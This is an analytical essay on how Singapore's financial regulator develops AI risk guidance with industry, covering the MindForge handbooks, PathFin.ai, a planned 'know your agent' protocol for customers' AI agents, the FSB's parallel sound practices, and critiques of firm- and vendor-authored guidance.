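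The next phase of SAFR deals with agents that belong to customers. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) reports that Chia advised consumers on 19 November not to give agents their passwords, because the safeguards are still inadequate. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank cannot tell whether the agent has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions. MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol so that the bank can check the agent's identity, whom it represents, what it may do, its origin and its reliability. The bank could then set terms for the agent and give it a separate secure channel.

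Customers' AI agents fall largely outside the handbook's approach. A bank neither builds nor buys these agents, so it has no vendor contract to amend and no natural place for them in its AI inventory. It may encounter thousands of them, each made by a company it has never dealt with.

MAS and the institute will set up a sandbox, a controlled setting for trials, to study two ways agents could use digital money. In the first, a company's agent would watch its cash and upcoming bills and decide when to move funds, using tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens). The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would decide which instructions to accept. In the second, customers' agents would make payments after a bank or payment company verified their identity and authority.

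Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent transacts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions. The protocol could supply evidence, such as proof that the customer had capped payments at S$500. But if the agent stayed under the cap and paid the wrong person, the protocol would not determine how the customer, the bank and the agent's maker should share the loss.

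## Kenneth Gay's case for writing guidance with industry

Since taking office, Gay has argued publicly that regulation can help firms adopt AI and that regulators and firms should learn from each other. Gay has said little about MindForge itself, so part of the argument has to be inferred from how MAS runs its related programmes.

### What Gay has said

In June 2025 Gay spoke at SuperAI, an AI conference in Singapore, on a panel with speakers from Amazon Web Services and DBS, both MindForge members. "We see regulation not as a constraint, but a strategic advantage," Gay said, according to King (2025) in *AI’s ethical frontier in finance*. Gay linked this advantage to the trust and safety built into Singapore's financial sector, and seems to expect customers and firms to use AI more readily in a financial centre they trust.

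Gay also said that MAS uses AI itself. It began with machine learning for fraud detection, and now uses its own language models to scan for emerging issues, summarise compliance material and collect news. Its staff also have to worry about what a summary leaves out, so this experience should help MAS understand the problems firms bring to it.

Annabel Lee of Amazon Web Services made the panel's explicit call for co-development, in which governments, cloud providers and financial institutions would work together. King reports that all three speakers wanted AI in finance to be ethical and scalable. Gay's agreement on that aim does not mean he endorsed cloud companies helping to write guidance.

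On 12 November 2025, the day before MAS published its draft Guidelines, MAS and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced a partnership on AI in finance, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *UK-Singapore Strategic Partnership*. They planned to test AI products jointly and share what they had learned. According to TechNode Global, Gay said MAS wanted adoption to be "both safe and scalable", and he hoped firms and regulators in the two countries would learn from each other's approaches to testing and preparing staff. This is closer to an argument for co-development, but Gay was talking about sharing experience, not drafting guidance.

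In a March 2026 MAS release carried by Mondo Visione, Gay called the finished toolkit "a major step forward", promised "a culture of continuous engagement" with industry, and named BuildFin.ai as the foundation for the next phase. So Gay expected the joint work to continue after publication. Gay didn't explain in the statement why firms should help write the guidance, or what MAS would do if it disagreed with them.

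Gay was also listed as a speaker at a 2026 session on who is responsible when AI agents trade, approve credit or move money. Point Zero Forum's *Governing AI Agents in Financial Services* gives the question but not Gay's answer. Gay's profile on the forum's site lists a second session, a roundtable that was to consider "collective AI toolkits", but doesn't include any remarks by Gay.

### How PathFin.ai works

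The reasoning is clearer in PathFin.ai, a programme Chia launched in July 2025 for financial institutions to share how they have used AI. According to TechNode Global, he wanted to reduce the time and effort firms spend finding, choosing and implementing AI tools. The programme would do this by building a library of use cases, good practices and products that the industry had validated.

That October, MAS's deputy chairman, Chee Hong Tat, said in his *Speech* at an Institute of Banking and Finance event that more than 30 financial institutions had AI functions in Singapore, while others were only beginning to adopt AI. He said exchanging knowledge would help the whole sector improve. Chee also launched an online knowledge hub, for which industry participants choose the successful use cases.

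Gay argues that the people who know most about using AI in finance work at the firms that already use it. A firm has little reason to publish its lessons on its own, so MAS brings firms together and gives them a common structure. Practitioners judge which examples are worth copying, and less advanced firms can use the results without repeating all the work, though each firm remains responsible for what it deploys.

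Chia and Chee said most of this about PathFin.ai, and Gay's remarks on the UK partnership support the part about learning from others. The explanation of why firms need MAS to bring them together is an inference.

Most of the argument also applies to MindForge. MAS convened the consortium, the handbooks draw on members' experience, any firm can read them, and each firm stays accountable for its own AI. But peer judgement works less well for risk controls than for use cases. A bank that recommends a fraud detection model can show how much fraud the model caught, but if it recommends a control, it may only be able to say that nothing went wrong, which might have been true without the control.

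### Gay's role in supervision

Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit for Banks* described the handbook as a sign of "a more collaborative supervisory approach", but that is the outlet's interpretation, not Gay's. Supervision involves checking firms and acting when their controls fall short, and Gay's statements on AI don't describe how MAS should do either.

Gay's job is consistent with this approach. According to the forum profile, Gay's group is responsible for development strategies that strengthen competitiveness, manage risks and make the financial sector more efficient. Gay has also worked in enforcement and so knows the regulatory side, but Gay's public argument is mainly about helping firms adopt AI safely.

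MAS has since assigned much of the joint work to its Future of Finance Institute. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026), MAS continues to set policy and develop regulation, while the institute works with industry to spread new technologies. The institute's planned output includes an updated AI risk toolkit with guides for deploying agents.

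This only partly separates the handbooks from supervision, because updates to the *Operationalisation Handbook* will reflect MAS's supervisory expectations. SAFR is not meant to reflect those expectations, so supervisors have more reason to treat the handbook as a description of normal good practice. Gay's approach is best understood as a way to help firms meet expectations that MAS itself sets, though what firms write may influence those expectations over time.

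### A similar approach at the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, proposed similar guidance in June 2026. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contains 12 practices, some with case studies from financial institutions. They cover largely the same topics as the handbooks, including board oversight, risk materiality, human oversight and third-party AI. The FSB calls them a "menu" and says they are not an international standard.

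Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the FSB workstream, so the resemblance is not independent support for MAS's approach. The FSB drew on input from firms and their technology vendors but issued the report itself, whereas MindForge's members are credited with writing the handbooks. The FSB's case studies also leave firms anonymous, while MindForge names three of the four firms in its own.

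The FSB collected few examples of failure, even though anonymity should make failures easier to admit. Freas, Werry and Simon, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, describe a bank that postponed a machine learning model it had built for trading. The model did not consistently beat the bank's existing one, its training data did not represent live conditions, and its complexity made it harder to evaluate. Two respondents to the FSB's consultation, the campaign group Better Markets and the assurance company EthicAI, identified this as the only case in which a firm held back.

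The FSB planned to publish a final version in October 2026. Several respondents to the June draft criticised features it shares with MindForge, so their responses are useful for judging MindForge too.

### Firms as authors

Firms that write guidance can steer it towards what they already do. If most members of a consortium review their vendors' AI once a year, they are likely to describe an annual review as good practice, and a supervisor who later asks for quarterly reviews may seem unreasonable.

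Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* warns that firms with a commercial reason to move fast could pick the practices that suit them from the FSB's menu, so the FSB's document "validates whatever an institution was already doing". The criticism applies at least as strongly to MindForge, where the firms help write the menu. Finance Watch's *Response to Consultation* says voluntary adoption will not be enough, and calls on authorities to develop standards that countries then write into law.

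The best reply is that MAS writes the Guidelines itself and can expect more than the consortium recommends. MAS also needs to know what firms can realistically do, and only they can tell it. Firms kept out of the drafting would still have influence through consultations. Most respondents on the FSB's list are financial firms, trade bodies and vendors, including the MindForge members UBS, United Overseas Bank and Manulife.

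That reply explains why firms should take part, but not why customers are absent. MindForge's published membership contains no consumer group. The new institute's board will have members from MAS, major financial institutions, technology firms and academia, with no seats announced for customers. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada, by contrast, brought consumer advocates and academics into a November 2025 workshop with banks and technology companies, according to its *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence workshop* (2025). Attending a workshop gives less influence than writing a handbook, but a consumer advocate might have asked how a claimant can challenge a refusal based on a faulty AI summary, a question that a claims department has less reason to raise.

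Some in the industry have the opposite worry. GFMA, which represents global capital markets firms, told the FSB that sound practices and case studies should not turn into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). Both worries could prove right, since the handbook may be too lenient on a large bank that helped write it and still become a de facto rule for a small fund manager that had no part in it.

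### Vendors as authors

The consortium that advised financial institutions on how to check vendors included several large vendors. A vendor has an interest in disclosure forms that accept general answers, especially about training data. It may also prefer guidance that focuses on the buyer's duties. If a bank is responsible for a model it cannot inspect, the model's maker may face less pressure to allow inspection.

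In MindForge's defence, vendors know which information they have and which tests their customers can run. A bank that writes a questionnaire on its own may ask for something no vendor can supply. A vendor would also find it awkward to reject a form that its own staff helped design. The rule that the buyer is accountable predates MindForge, and vendors did not invent it.

Their influence on the details is harder to judge from outside. The technology companies in the consortium could provide a practical test by publishing completed AI Cards, the handbook's disclosure form, for the services they sell to banks. If their answers about training data were specific enough for a risk team to use, the objection would be much weaker. Vague answers from companies that helped write the guidance would suggest that the form requires too little or depends too much on goodwill.

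### Large firms' practice and small firms' needs

The practices of MindForge's mostly large members may not suit a fund management firm with ten staff. A bank can have one team build a tool, another test it and a committee approve it, while one person at the small firm might do all three. Copying the bank's paperwork would take the firm time without making the review more independent.

MAS has tried to reach smaller and less experienced firms. Linklaters notes that the *Executive Handbook* is for institutions at different levels of AI maturity, and the new institute intends to help firms of all sizes. Maturity doesn't always follow size, though, since a large insurer can be a beginner. PathFin.ai also has far more participants than MindForge's 24 financial firms. It had more than 80 participating institutions when Chee spoke in October 2025, and more than 200 by the following June, according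 to Goh (2026), in *New institute to help financial sector adopt AI and implement new technologies*.

The usual answer to the remaining problem is proportionality, which can mean two things. The FSB's draft would let smaller or simpler institutions apply only the relevant practices, or modify them. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* argues that a small firm should instead apply every practice in less depth. For a low-risk tool, a short written risk rating in a register could be enough. For a high-risk tool, someone independent would challenge the rating before deployment, and the firm would later compare it with actual outcomes.

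EthicAI's version seems better for the firms MAS is trying to help. A small lender's credit model can harm an applicant as badly as a large bank's can, so the lender still needs some testing and oversight. Better Markets also wants the minimum to depend on the risk of the use case rather than the size of the firm. But EthicAI says few people can turn a general framework into the right tests for a particular tool, and small firms may be unable to hire them. A shared pool of reviewers would probably help a ten-person fund manager more than another handbook would.

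### What peer approval can prove

Experienced practitioners can tell whether a control is practical, what it costs and where staff are likely to get around it, but they are less able to tell whether it prevents harm. Suppose ten firms adopt a control and none has a serious AI incident in the following year. If each firm would have had a 5% chance of an incident without the control, and the incidents are independent, there was already about a 60% chance that none of the ten would have one. Even a perfect control would only raise that chance to 100%, which is less than double, so the firms' satisfaction with the control is weak evidence that it works.

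A measured improvement can mislead too. One bank in the FSB's case studies uses an agentic system that proposes new fraud detection rules for people to approve. Freas and colleagues report that the system now drives 75% of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses over half a year by more than 20% from the same period a year earlier. That is stronger evidence than a colleague's recommendation, but criminals may have changed their targets, and the overall reduction doesn't show how much the human approval step contributed.

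The reply to this objection is that firms are already deploying AI and cannot wait for conclusive trials. A control that several experienced teams have used is usually a better starting point than one nobody has tried. This justifies publishing the handbook, though a control's inclusion in it is not proof that the control works.

Evidence of adoption has similar limits. PathFin.ai's growth shows that firms want to take part, but not how many changed their controls as a result, and it is not direct evidence that firms use MindForge's handbooks. Consortium members' accounts of using the handbook are self-reported, and a member could truthfully claim to use it after adopting only the inventory. EthicAI, which sells independent assessments and so has a commercial interest in the point, usefully distinguishes practices that firms have actually performed from those they have only adopted. It wants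 conclusions tied to evidence that a supervisor can examine, such as how oversight affected outcomes for customers.

Some of that evidence would be easy to produce. A health insurer could take 100 old claim files, remove one important fact from each file's AI summary, and give the files and summaries to handlers who don't know which facts are missing. Half the handlers would follow the insurer's usual review procedure. The others would form their own view of the file before seeing the summary, a safeguard EthicAI recommends for critical decisions. The insurer could then compare how many omissions each group caught and how long the work took. If several MindForge members ran the same test and published the results, including the failures, smaller insurers would have a much better reason to copy the safeguard than large insurers' approval.
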